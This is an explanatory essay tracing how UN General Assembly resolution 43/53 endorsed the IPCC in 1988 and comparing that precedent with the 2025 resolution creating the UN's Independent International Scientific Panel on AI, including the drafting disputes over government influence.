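# UN General Assembly Resolution 43/53 (1988) and the IPCC as a Precedent for the UN Scientific Panel on AI

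## What the General Assembly did for the IPCC in 1988

On 6 December 1988 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 43/53, on protecting the global climate. In it, member states recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind" and endorsed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of governments that publishes reports written by scientists. Two UN agencies had created the IPCC, though the Assembly is commonly credited with doing so, and the panel held its first session while the resolution was still being drafted. The episode has drawn new attention since governments took up the idea of a similar panel for artificial intelligence, which the Assembly established in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

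The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote, can make recommendations to states on a subject such as climate. It can also set up UN bodies and give them work. The draft of Resolution 43/53 went first to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. The decisions that created the IPCC were made by the governing bodies of two agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), through which national weather services cooperate, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which dates from 1972 and keeps the state of the environment under review.

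### From Villach to an intergovernmental panel

The IPCC's origins go back to a 1985 workshop in Villach, Austria, that WMO and UNEP organised with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The scientists, who attended in a personal capacity, agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a warming greater than any in human history. They urged researchers and policymakers to start examining possible policies together. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces what happened next inside the sponsoring organisations.

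Their first response, in July 1986, was the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had six members, two from each sponsor, but no budget or specific mandate, and it did not have to report to its sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who sat on it and later chaired the IPCC, remembered it as having "no money and no muscle". Another member, Gordon Goodman, found foundation money for two workshops in late 1987, whose participants proposed that governments hold warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that science could support one threshold for so many different natural and social systems, and he regards the choice of a tolerable level as a value judgment that scientists had no special qualification to make. The advisory group last met in 1990.

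The intergovernmental alternative came out of a disagreement within the US government. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just guided the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer to adoption and wanted a climate treaty to follow. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action, and in 1986 US agencies discussed his letter without agreeing on an answer. The Department of Energy objected to basing a treaty on the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the remedies expensive. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. An "intergovernmental mechanism" for scientific assessment gave the Energy Department official experts, the White House more time, and the other two agencies a process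 that might draw more countries towards a treaty. WMO and the United States reportedly also wanted to keep Tolba from running the climate process as he had run the ozone one.

*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, puts more weight on the American wish for control. No political forum for climate negotiations existed in 1988, so a panel of governments would let Washington keep tight control of any policy discussion. Other countries had their own reasons to want a seat. Bolin told the climatologist Stephen Schneider in the mid-1980s that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers had played no part. The evidence on American motives is thinner than two histories might suggest, because the chapter draws heavily on Agrawala and both rely on the same 1995 article for the dispute between agencies.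 Agrawala calls much of the design work "shrouded in mystery".

In May 1987 WMO's Congress asked for arrangements to advance the science of greenhouse gases. WMO's Executive Council then requested an intergovernmental mechanism, to be set up jointly with UNEP. Agrawala dates this request to June 1987, while *Origin and Design* dates it to May and treats it as the IPCC's founding. UNEP's governing body soon gave its support. In March 1988 WMO's Secretary-General wrote to governments to ask whether they wished to join the panel, by then called the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

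The IPCC's secretariat counts a later decision, WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), as the founding one in IPCC (2007), a summary of the panel's terms of reference. In that resolution, WMO's Executive Council agreed that the panel "should be established". The panel was to assess the science of climate change, including what governments would need to judge the consequences, and to formulate "realistic response strategies". It would report to the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP. Governments alone would choose their representatives, although the Council recommended senior people with some knowledge of science and environmental policy.

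WMO had asked for the IPCC a year before the World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere (1988) met in Toronto in late June, so the conference cannot have prompted the panel's creation. Some accounts still trace the IPCC to Toronto, and Michael Oppenheimer, who took part, wrote afterwards that the conference had provided impetus for forming it. More than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries attended. They called for a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, for a framework convention on the atmosphere, and for governments to support the IPCC, which they already referred to by name.

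Thirty-five governments sent representatives to the IPCC's first session, in Geneva on 9–11 November 1988, according to *Conferences & Meetings*, a contemporary notice. The representatives created three working groups, with a British chair for science, a Soviet chair for impacts and an American chair for response strategies. At the session, the Maltese delegate drew attention to a draft resolution that Malta had submitted to the General Assembly two weeks before.

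### Malta's initiative and the route to adoption

Malta approached climate as a problem of international law. Climate Home News (2018) credits a warning from David Attard, a law professor, with inspiring the government to act. On 9 September 1988 the Maltese ambassador to the UN asked for a new item on the Assembly's agenda. Malta's *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988) sought a declaration "proclaiming climate as part of the common heritage of mankind".

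That phrase already had a legal meaning. Malta had brought the question of the seabed to the Assembly in 1967, and "common heritage" later became the legal term for the deep seabed, which no state may claim as its own and whose benefits states are supposed to share. Applying the phrase to the climate would have invited arguments about ownership. The weaker idea of "common concern" treats a problem as every state's legitimate business without changing rights over territory and resources.

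Malta's first draft, dated 26 October, was the UN General Assembly's *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988). It kept "heritage" in the title but already used the weaker phrase "common concern" in paragraph 1, the part of the text that mattered. The revised draft of 18 November, the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), dropped "heritage" from the title.

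The Second Committee's report to the plenary, the UN General Assembly's *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (30 November 1988), records how the Assembly and the Committee handled Malta's proposal. On 23 September the Assembly added Malta's item to its agenda and referred it to the Committee, on the understanding that the plenary would hear it first. Malta's foreign minister, Vincent Tabone, presented it there in October. Malta introduced its draft resolution in the Committee on 2 November, and delegations negotiated the wording in informal consultations. On 23 November a vice-chair of the Committee announced that the delegations had agreed on a revised text. Nineteen states joined Malta as sponsors, including the United Kingdom, India, Canada, Poland and five Pacific island countries, but not the United States. The Committee adopted the text without a vote,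 after which the American and Egyptian delegates made statements.

The plenary also adopted the resolution without a vote on 6 December, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. This means that no state asked for a vote, but states could still have been quite reluctant in private. The changes between Malta's first draft and the final text give some idea of where the reluctance lay.

| Subject | Malta's draft, 26 October | Text adopted on 6 December |
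|---|---|---|
| Need for action | "urgent action must be taken" | "necessary and timely action should be taken" |
| Economic and social consequences | "severe" | "potentially severe" |
| Founding of the IPCC | The Assembly "welcomes" it | The Assembly "endorses" it |
| Work of the IPCC | Scientific assessments | Scientific assessments and "realistic response strategies" |
| Deadline for a review | "possibly within the next eighteen months" | "as soon as possible" |
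| Climate treaty | "a future international convention" | "a possible future international convention" |

Nearly all the edits made in the consultations softened Malta's language, but those concerning the IPCC used a firmer verb and gave the panel a wider task. This is consistent with governments being wary of commitments but content to have the subject studied, although the Committee's report does not record who asked for which change.

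### Paragraphs 1, 5, 7 and 10

The UN General Assembly adopted *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* on 6 December 1988. The resolution has thirteen operative paragraphs, the numbered clauses that set out the Assembly's actions rather than its reasons. Four matter most for the IPCC and the later treaty.

In paragraph 1 the Assembly recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind", because life on earth depends on climate. This recognition creates no obligations, but it gives states a reason to discuss at the UN what they might otherwise treat as domestic energy policy. The Assembly recalled the phrase in its climate resolutions of 1989 and 1990.

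WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC. In paragraph 5 of resolution 43/53, the General Assembly endorses their action "in jointly establishing" the panel and expresses appreciation for "the work already initiated". The Assembly also took its description of the panel's job from WMO. The reference to internationally coordinated assessments of the magnitude, timing and impact of climate change repeats WMO's 1987 request almost word for word, and the phrase "realistic response strategies" comes from WMO's 1988 resolution. Ministers who met at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in November 1989 described the roles the same way in a declaration that the General Assembly circulated as a document. They wrote that UNEP and WMO had established the IPCC and that resolution 43/53 had "recognized" it.

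In paragraph 7, the Assembly called on all relevant parts of the UN system to support the IPCC's work. Malta's first draft had listed twelve of them, including the World Bank and the World Health Organization, but the final version names none. The paragraph provides no money or staff and doesn't change whom the panel reports to. At the end of 1989, the Assembly welcomed a trust fund that had been set up for the IPCC and urged rich countries to pay into it so that experts from poorer countries could attend meetings.

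Paragraph 10 is the one with real content of the Assembly's own. It contains a request to the heads of WMO and UNEP, "utilizing" the IPCC, to start work immediately on a "comprehensive review and recommendations" covering five subjects:

- the state of knowledge of climate and climatic change;
- programmes and studies on the social and economic impact;
- possible strategies to delay, limit or mitigate the harm;
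- existing legal instruments with a bearing on climate, and how states might strengthen them;
- elements for a possible future convention on climate.

WMO had already assigned the IPCC the first three tasks, more or less. The last two were new, and they involved a scientific assessment body in drafting treaties.

The Assembly addressed its request to the two agency heads because the IPCC answered to their governing bodies and had no duty to report to the Assembly. In 1989, WMO's Executive Council formally asked the IPCC to carry out paragraph 10 and deliver an interim report by September 1990. This deadline was only a few months later than the one delegations had removed from Malta's draft.

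Malta's draft had some influence on the IPCC before the Assembly voted. Agrawala reports that it added to the pressure to include response strategies in the panel's work, and that its legal items led the panel's secretary, N. Sundararaman, to raise the possibility of five working groups instead of three. Tolba proposed three in his opening address, most delegations agreed, and the legal questions went to the working group on responses. WMO had included response strategies in its own resolution some months earlier, so the legal work is the part of the IPCC's first programme most likely to have come from Malta's draft.

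### From the resolution to the climate convention

The IPCC finished its first assessment report in August 1990, and the Second World Climate Conference's *Final Conference Statement* (1990) lists it among the subjects that scientists from 116 countries discussed that autumn. The Assembly had already tied the treaty timetable to the report in December 1989, when it recommended in resolution 44/207 that negotiations on a framework convention begin as soon as possible after the IPCC adopted its interim report. It also complained that developing countries still had only a limited part in the panel, and told the IPCC to address this.

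A year later, in resolution 45/212, the UN General Assembly took charge of the negotiations. It set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee under its auspices, open to all member states. The committee was to hold its first session in Washington in February 1991 and finish before the Rio conference of June 1992. The Assembly asked the committee's secretariat to put the IPCC's report before that first session, "including its paper on legal measures", and to stay in close touch with the panel so that the panel could answer negotiators' questions. Governments met the target, and at Rio, according to AIP's *International Cooperation*, they promised to avoid dangerous climate change and set up a framework for later conferences. The convention entered into force in 1994.

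Resolution 43/53 deserves a modest share of the credit for this. The paper on legal measures responds to a request in paragraph 10, and the heads of state of the non-aligned countries cited the resolution as their basis when they called for a convention in September 1989. But the demand for a treaty had other sources. UNEP called for one in a 1985 planning document, as did the Toronto participants in June 1988, and UNEP's Governing Council and the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies in 1989. It is hard to believe that these calls would have come to nothing without the resolution.

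The case for crediting the IPCC's design is stronger. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental character had educated many government officials about the problem and made them readier to negotiate. This is one participant's judgment, and WMO and UNEP were responsible for making the panel intergovernmental. The Assembly contributed by widening the panel's agenda to include a convention and, two years later, providing a place to negotiate one.

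Diplomats and lawyers would call resolution 43/53 a procedural precedent, an earlier act cited to show that a body can proceed in a certain way. Such a precedent does not bind the Assembly to do the same again. In 1988 the Assembly showed that it can endorse an assessment panel that others have founded and send it questions through the panel's parent agencies. It later showed that it can open treaty talks that draw on the answers. The resolution is not an example of the Assembly designing a scientific panel, because the Assembly had no part in designing the IPCC.

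### How the IPCC works now

Most of what people mean by "the IPCC model" developed later. By Agrawala's account, the panel had its intergovernmental status, two parent agencies, broad scope, three working groups and a small bureau to coordinate them by November 1988. The elaborate review process and closer links with treaty negotiators came afterwards. According to an IPCC paper posted in 2018, WMO and UNEP supplied broad terms of reference, and the panel then decided its own structure, principles and work programme. Resolution 43/53 does not mention the plenary, the rules for choosing authors, the review stages or the approval of summaries.

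Today, the IPCC's 195 member governments meet in plenary to elect the bureau, decide which reports to commission and agree on outlines. Unpaid scientists then write the reports from published research. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) report in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the sixth assessment involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and ran to around 8,000 pages.

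*Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) describes how IPCC drafts are reviewed. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the third. Each working group also produces a summary for policymakers, the version most officials will read. Governments approve the summary line by line in a plenary session, but accept the full report without line-by-line approval. The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The interval between them was five to seven years until the most recent one, which took nine.

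Line-by-line approval is slow, and Agrawala noted as early as 1997 that many people saw the summaries as politically negotiated, which made them somewhat less credible. But according to Buck and colleagues, governments that have agreed to every sentence of a summary do not usually dispute its findings in later climate negotiations. An assessment that scientists issued on their own authority might be quicker and just as accurate, but governments could disown it more easily.

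The bargain depends on governments' willingness to let the work proceed, which has been in doubt in the current cycle. At the session in Lima in October 2025, more than two years into the seventh assessment, the plenary again failed to agree on when the three working groups should deliver their reports. Most members wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. A smaller but growing group wanted a longer schedule, arguing that many governments, particularly in developing countries, lack the staff to review overlapping drafts before approval. Supporters of the shorter schedule replied that a longer one would discourage volunteer authors in those same countries. In the two previous cycles, the plenary had agreed on the timetable with little difficulty.

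Delegates also could not approve the minutes of their last two meetings. Saudi Arabia objected to wording in one set that indicated how much support a proposal had received, and then to a suggestion from Germany, France and others to name the countries behind each position. Templeton and colleagues report that some delegates worried governments were micromanaging the bureau. Work on the seventh assessment continued, with authors already selected and a budget for 2026, but the plenary postponed the decision on the timetable to its next session, in Bangkok in March 2026.

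## How the IPCC became a model for AI, 2018 to 2024

The idea of an IPCC for AI dates from 2018, when France and Canada proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. By September 2024, researchers, technology executives and a UN advisory body had proposed their own versions, and UN member states had agreed to create a panel. Most supporters admired either how the IPCC gathers research or its standing with governments. Few wanted governments to approve the text of the new panel's reports, although the IPCC owes much of its standing to such approval.

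### The French and Canadian plan

According to Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, President Emmanuel Macron proposed the panel in March 2018 when he released France's AI strategy. He and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced it in June, before a summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. That November, in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) promised "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". He wanted scientists, civil society and innovators to take part. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, would help the panel follow innovation, and UNESCO would support its work on ethics.

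The mandate the two governments announced in December resembled the IPCC less than the speech had suggested. The Prime Minister of Canada described a panel that would bring together scientists, companies, civil society and governments, and would write reports when its members asked for them. Possible themes included access to data, trust in AI and the future of work. The mandate contains no schedule of comprehensive assessments and no procedure for governments to approve findings, and it doesn't mention the IPCC. It does keep the aim of making the panel a "global point of reference".

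In *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back*, Chivot objected that month that the IPCC's approach suits climate science, "where there is an objective truth", but cannot settle ethical questions about AI or tell countries how much economic disruption to accept. The objection is a fair warning about a panel whose themes include equity and trust, but it is less persuasive against scientific panels in general, since many disputes about AI are factual, such as what a system can do or how many people have lost work to it. The IPCC also covers policies on which countries disagree, aiming to inform their choices without making them.

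Miailhe supported the plan but listed several criticisms of the IPCC that an AI panel would have to address, including that it was imprecise about degrees of certainty and paid too little attention to political and cultural context. He also wanted closer scrutiny of "grey literature" (work outside peer-reviewed journals), which in AI ranged from reports by national academies to scaremongering. *Making Sense of AI* (2019), a paper by the Swiss think tank foraus, proposed the IPCC as a model for filling some gaps in AI governance, such as monitoring technical progress, and promoted Geneva as a hub.

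In May 2019, France and Canada were still recruiting partners, especially within the G7 (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). By May 2020, the project had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Fifteen founding members launched it that June. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents the launch as the result of two years' work on the original plan. The partnership researched a range of AI issues, but by 2024 it had only 28 member countries and the European Union, far fewer than the IPCC, and the OECD had absorbed it.

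### The proposals of 2023 and the Bletchley report

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew attention to the most capable AI systems, and researchers again looked to the IPCC as a model, this time with a narrower focus on those systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would convene experts to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and ways to manage them. Its models were the IPCC, the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart (IPBES) and the panel that assesses ozone science under the Montreal Protocol.

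They took from the IPCC the aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". They mentioned line-by-line approval only as an option for a commission that put legitimacy first. They preferred a clear buffer between the experts and officials with national interests to defend.

Ho and colleagues were not confident that the commission would work. For a recent IPCC report, 234 scientists had drawn on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. The commission could hold workshops and publish research agendas to attract more scientists. But if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the commission would have no mature body of research to help it resist political pressure. A commission with broad political representation might therefore fail to reach a scientific consensus, and advisory panels with less official authority might be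 needed to keep up with the pace of change.

In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, published an opinion piece in the Financial Times, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They borrowed the IPCC's practice of gathering existing science instead of doing its own research, as Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel* explains. Their panel would be led by experts and would also make predictions. Eight days later Suleyman, Cuéllar and five colleagues (2023) presented the plan in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. One of the five was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose models the panel would have had to assess.

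Governments soon commissioned a report but did not set up a panel. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government ordered a review of the science on risks from advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, led the review. An interim version was ready for the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024.

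*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) called Bengio's report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of AI's risks, given the little time available, but also described its limits. The report covered only general-purpose systems and only their risks, and the Irish representative on its advisory panel found the tone "excessively negative". Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record their dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control under rules that the UK alone had set. The writers used published sources, some of them not peer-reviewed, and had no way to use companies' confidential data. The initial mandate lasted a year.

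Bengio's report synthesised published research, as the IPCC does, and had some government review, but no government had to agree to any of its wording.

### The case for two reports

By August 2024, drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, included a scientific panel on AI that would report yearly. Pouget and colleagues, drawing on an expert workshop held that July, thought the UN was about to ask too much of one body, and proposed two separate reports. One would need to satisfy every government, so it would cover benefits as well as risks and give officials a say in the drafting. The other would be narrow, quick and controlled by scientists in order to keep up with the most advanced systems.

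The UN report would follow the IPCC's model, with scientists and policymakers producing it together over several years. Its working groups would cover different subjects so that countries at every level of AI development had a reason to take part. Pouget and colleagues valued the negotiation as well as the text, because the same officials would meet again in other forums and help to make policy at home. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving states.

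The second report would appear at least once a year and deal only with risks from advanced AI. Independent academics would have editorial control, and governments might at most endorse the list of questions. It would need a permanent home outside the UN, and Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates:

- The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge and links with companies, but its members were few and mostly friendly with one another.
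- The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports, but was unlikely to be able to include China as an equal partner.
- The International Science Council, successor to the federation that had helped to organise the Villach workshop in 1985, had less political baggage and less secure funding.

The two bodies could share experts and observe each other's meetings, and the UN could formally request the yearly report as input to its own report. Neither would have to wait for the other to publish. Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable choice if the world could sustain only one process.

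Their case rests on four differences between AI and climate as subjects of assessment: AI changes faster, companies hold much of the evidence, the subject is broader, and governments see a greater strategic stake in it. Of these, only the speed of change and the governments' strategic stake count against the IPCC's procedure.

The most obvious problem with the IPCC model is that it is slow. At the IPCC's usual pace, an assessment cycle that began with the release of ChatGPT would end between 2027 and 2029. No account of the most advanced systems could stay useful for that long. Speed matters less for questions that change more slowly, such as what poorer countries need to benefit from AI, and a negotiated report on those could still be worth the wait.

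Rivalry makes approval harder because every government would be negotiating over a technology it wants for its economy and security. Pouget and colleagues conceded that the IPCC model might be too ambitious. Similar bodies created later had been less influential, and the IPCC itself had become more politicised, even before its members' 2025 dispute in Lima over the timetable. Critics had also accused it of softening its predictions to reach agreement. But rivalry is a reason to seek governments' consent, since a report that the main AI powers disown cannot support an agreement between them.

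The breadth of AI as a subject is a reason not to rely on a single body to assess it. A report broad enough to interest most countries would have limited room for advanced AI, and a narrow one would lose the interest of the many governments that worry more about missing AI's benefits. Breadth is not a reason to reject the IPCC as a model, since its working groups already divide up a wide subject.

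Companies keep private much of the newest data on what their systems can do and how people use them, which would be a problem for any assessor. Bengio's team of independent experts had no better access to this data than a panel of governments would have had, so splitting the work between two bodies does not solve the problem. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on, which would help either report.

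### What the UN's advisers recommended

The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023, recommended a single panel with no role for governments in approving its findings. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, names the IPCC, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, the biodiversity panel and a scientific committee on Antarctica among the precedents. It adds that none is perfectly suited to AI and that the UN should not copy any of them directly.

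The panel would start with 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines, serving unpaid and in their personal capacity. Member states would nominate some of them and others would put themselves forward, much as happened with the Advisory Body. They would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and on where scientists agreed. They would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The panel would have an initial term of three to five years and build on other work, including Bengio's report.

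This was close to the arrangement Pouget and colleagues had warned against. But the Advisory Body's main concern was that 118 countries had joined none of the seven AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, which included the Global Partnership on AI. A UN panel could include experts from those countries and still report every year if it did not have to negotiate each sentence.

Despite these differences, the Advisory Body used the IPCC as an example of what a panel could achieve. It credited the IPCC's reports with building shared knowledge, making cooperation easier and steering climate negotiators towards concrete results. It also proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI, and compared the panel's link to this dialogue with the IPCC's link to the UN climate conferences. The comparison overstates the dialogue's authority, because the climate conferences bring together the parties to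 a treaty, who can take decisions under it. The AI dialogue would be a place to share practices, report incidents voluntarily and discuss the panel's findings "as appropriate".

None of the proposals from 2018 to 2024 invoked resolution 43/53. Their precedent was the IPCC as an institution, and often the working rules it adopted after 1988, which are not in the resolution. The closest parallel to the Assembly's 1988 request for elements of a climate convention is near the end of the Advisory Body's report. The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency, but suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on when one might become necessary, for example if developers were close to building systems that nobody could control.

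### The Global Digital Compact

In the same month, UN member states committed in the Global Digital Compact to establishing, within the UN, a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with balanced geographical representation. The panel was to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing initiatives and research networks. Member states also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A later negotiating draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), describes both commitments as decisions of the General Assembly.

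Minkara, on the website of the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the AI Panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The timing broadly supports this, since the Advisory Body made a similar recommendation in its interim report, before states finished negotiating the Compact.

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, resolution 79/1, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024. Before adopting the Pact, the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider a Russian amendment on non-interference in states' domestic affairs. The word "independent" in the panel's title suggested a body closer to the Advisory Body's design than to the IPCC, but the Compact did not specify how many members the panel would have, how they would be chosen or whether governments would approve their reports. Two co-facilitators, one from a developed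 country and one from a developing country, were to lead further negotiations on the terms of reference.

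## The 2025 resolution on the AI Panel, compared with the 1988 resolution

In 1988 the General Assembly endorsed a panel that two agencies had already founded, whereas in 2025 it created the AI Panel itself. Resolution 79/325 specifies who sits on the AI Panel, how often it reports and which uses of AI are outside its scope, all of which resolution 43/53 omits or leaves vague for the IPCC. It also gives governments much less control over the AI Panel than they have over the IPCC. A draft from May 2025 would have given them more, but the diplomats leading the talks dropped the idea within three weeks.

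### From two committees to one panel

Those diplomats were Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. After consultations in January and February, they collected the main ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper described a panel of independent experts that would report at least once a year, with a selection committee overseeing open nominations. It did not settle the number of experts or who would choose the selection committee.

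The first full text, the "zero draft" of 19 March, provided for two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member Expert Committee, which would choose the research topics and oversee every report. The Assembly would elect a 40-member Advisory Committee, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. Members of both would serve in their personal capacity.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) liked the small Expert Committee. It wanted company scientists to be eligible, and a clear statement that the panel would summarise existing research and not conduct its own. Seven civil society organisations and three individual experts were more worried about governments. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), they called the design "government-centric" and warned that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise"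 the panel's findings. Their concern was reasonable, because the draft said only that the Advisory Committee would "contribute" to reports, which could mean anything from supplying data to rewriting conclusions.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a paper from an Oxford research group, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall proposed giving governments a larger role. A council of 40 member states, elected by the Assembly for three-year terms, would replace the Advisory Committee and approve the experts and the annual report. The council could change the experts' text only if two-thirds of its members, or 27 states, agreed to a particular amendment. Any member could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough.

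Morse and colleagues took the idea of a governing council from the UN's civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies. They argued that governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved, and that a yearly report left no time for the kind of consensus the IPCC requires. Their voting rule would stop a few states from blocking a finding, which is an advantage over the IPCC's procedure. But it would also let 27 governments overrule the experts on a question of fact.

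The first revised draft, on 15 May, gave governments a weaker role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project that followed the talks, describes a single panel of 40 experts and a new "Plenary on AI". The plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and provide input. It would also elect half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half. No other draft came as close to the IPCC's plenary, although the summary does not mention a power to approve reports.

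The United Nations' *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025), which accompanied the second revision of the draft resolution on 4 June, refers to "bridging proposals" on points where states disagreed. That revision dropped the plenary and the appointment committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint, and the panel would brief the Assembly once a year. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the new draft had less detail than earlier ones about the panel and the Global Dialogue, the yearly meeting on AI governance.

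### The dispute over government influence

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted governments to have a "tenuous link" to the panel through which they could guide its administration and governance. It also wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

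This account comes from one side's negotiator, but the drafts and public statements are consistent with it. Under the second and third revisions, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The fourth, on 17 July, left this out. In *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called it the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A list of UN documents reproduced in *AI governance cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, so at least one delegation probably objected. The text the Assembly adopted on 26 August again required the Secretary-General to consider member states' nominations.

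At the adoption, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc. Its statement listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and a "strong intergovernmental framework" among the group's priorities (Group of 77, 2025). Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The developing countries had regained the clause on nominations and secured briefings for the Assembly up to twice a year, but they did not get any means of guiding the panel.

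According to Oweke, nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third made disclosure compulsory. The third revision also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of any nationality. The fourth replaced the nationality limit with a limit on affiliation, and the final text includes both limits. Company employees may still serve, and four of the first 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

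The military exclusion also widened during the talks. In the second revision, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists an explicit exclusion among the additions of 24 June, which limited the resolution itself to non-military AI. The fourth revision extended the exclusion to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept this wider version. That text includes no test for research with both civilian and military uses, such as finding flaws in software, so the panel will have to decide which research is excluded.

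### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Resolution 43/53 (1988) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of the panel | The Assembly "endorses" the action of WMO and UNEP | The Assembly "establishes" the panel "within the United Nations" |
| Members | Governments, under WMO's founding decision | 40 individuals in their personal capacity |
| Choice of members | No provision | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints, for three years |
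| Support | The two parent agencies, with an appeal to other UN bodies | The UN Secretariat, "within existing resources and mandates" |
| Task | Assessments, response strategies and elements for a possible treaty | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research |
| Timing | One review "as soon as possible" | One report a year |
| Military matters | No exclusion | Outside the panel's scope |
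| Route through the Assembly | Second Committee, then plenary | Plenary only |
| Adoption | Without a vote | Without a vote |
| Follow-up | The subject returns to the agenda the next year | The Assembly may decide on continuation at its 82nd session |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that the Assembly created the AI Panel and can change its terms or end it. The IPCC would have existed even if the Assembly had rejected resolution 43/53.

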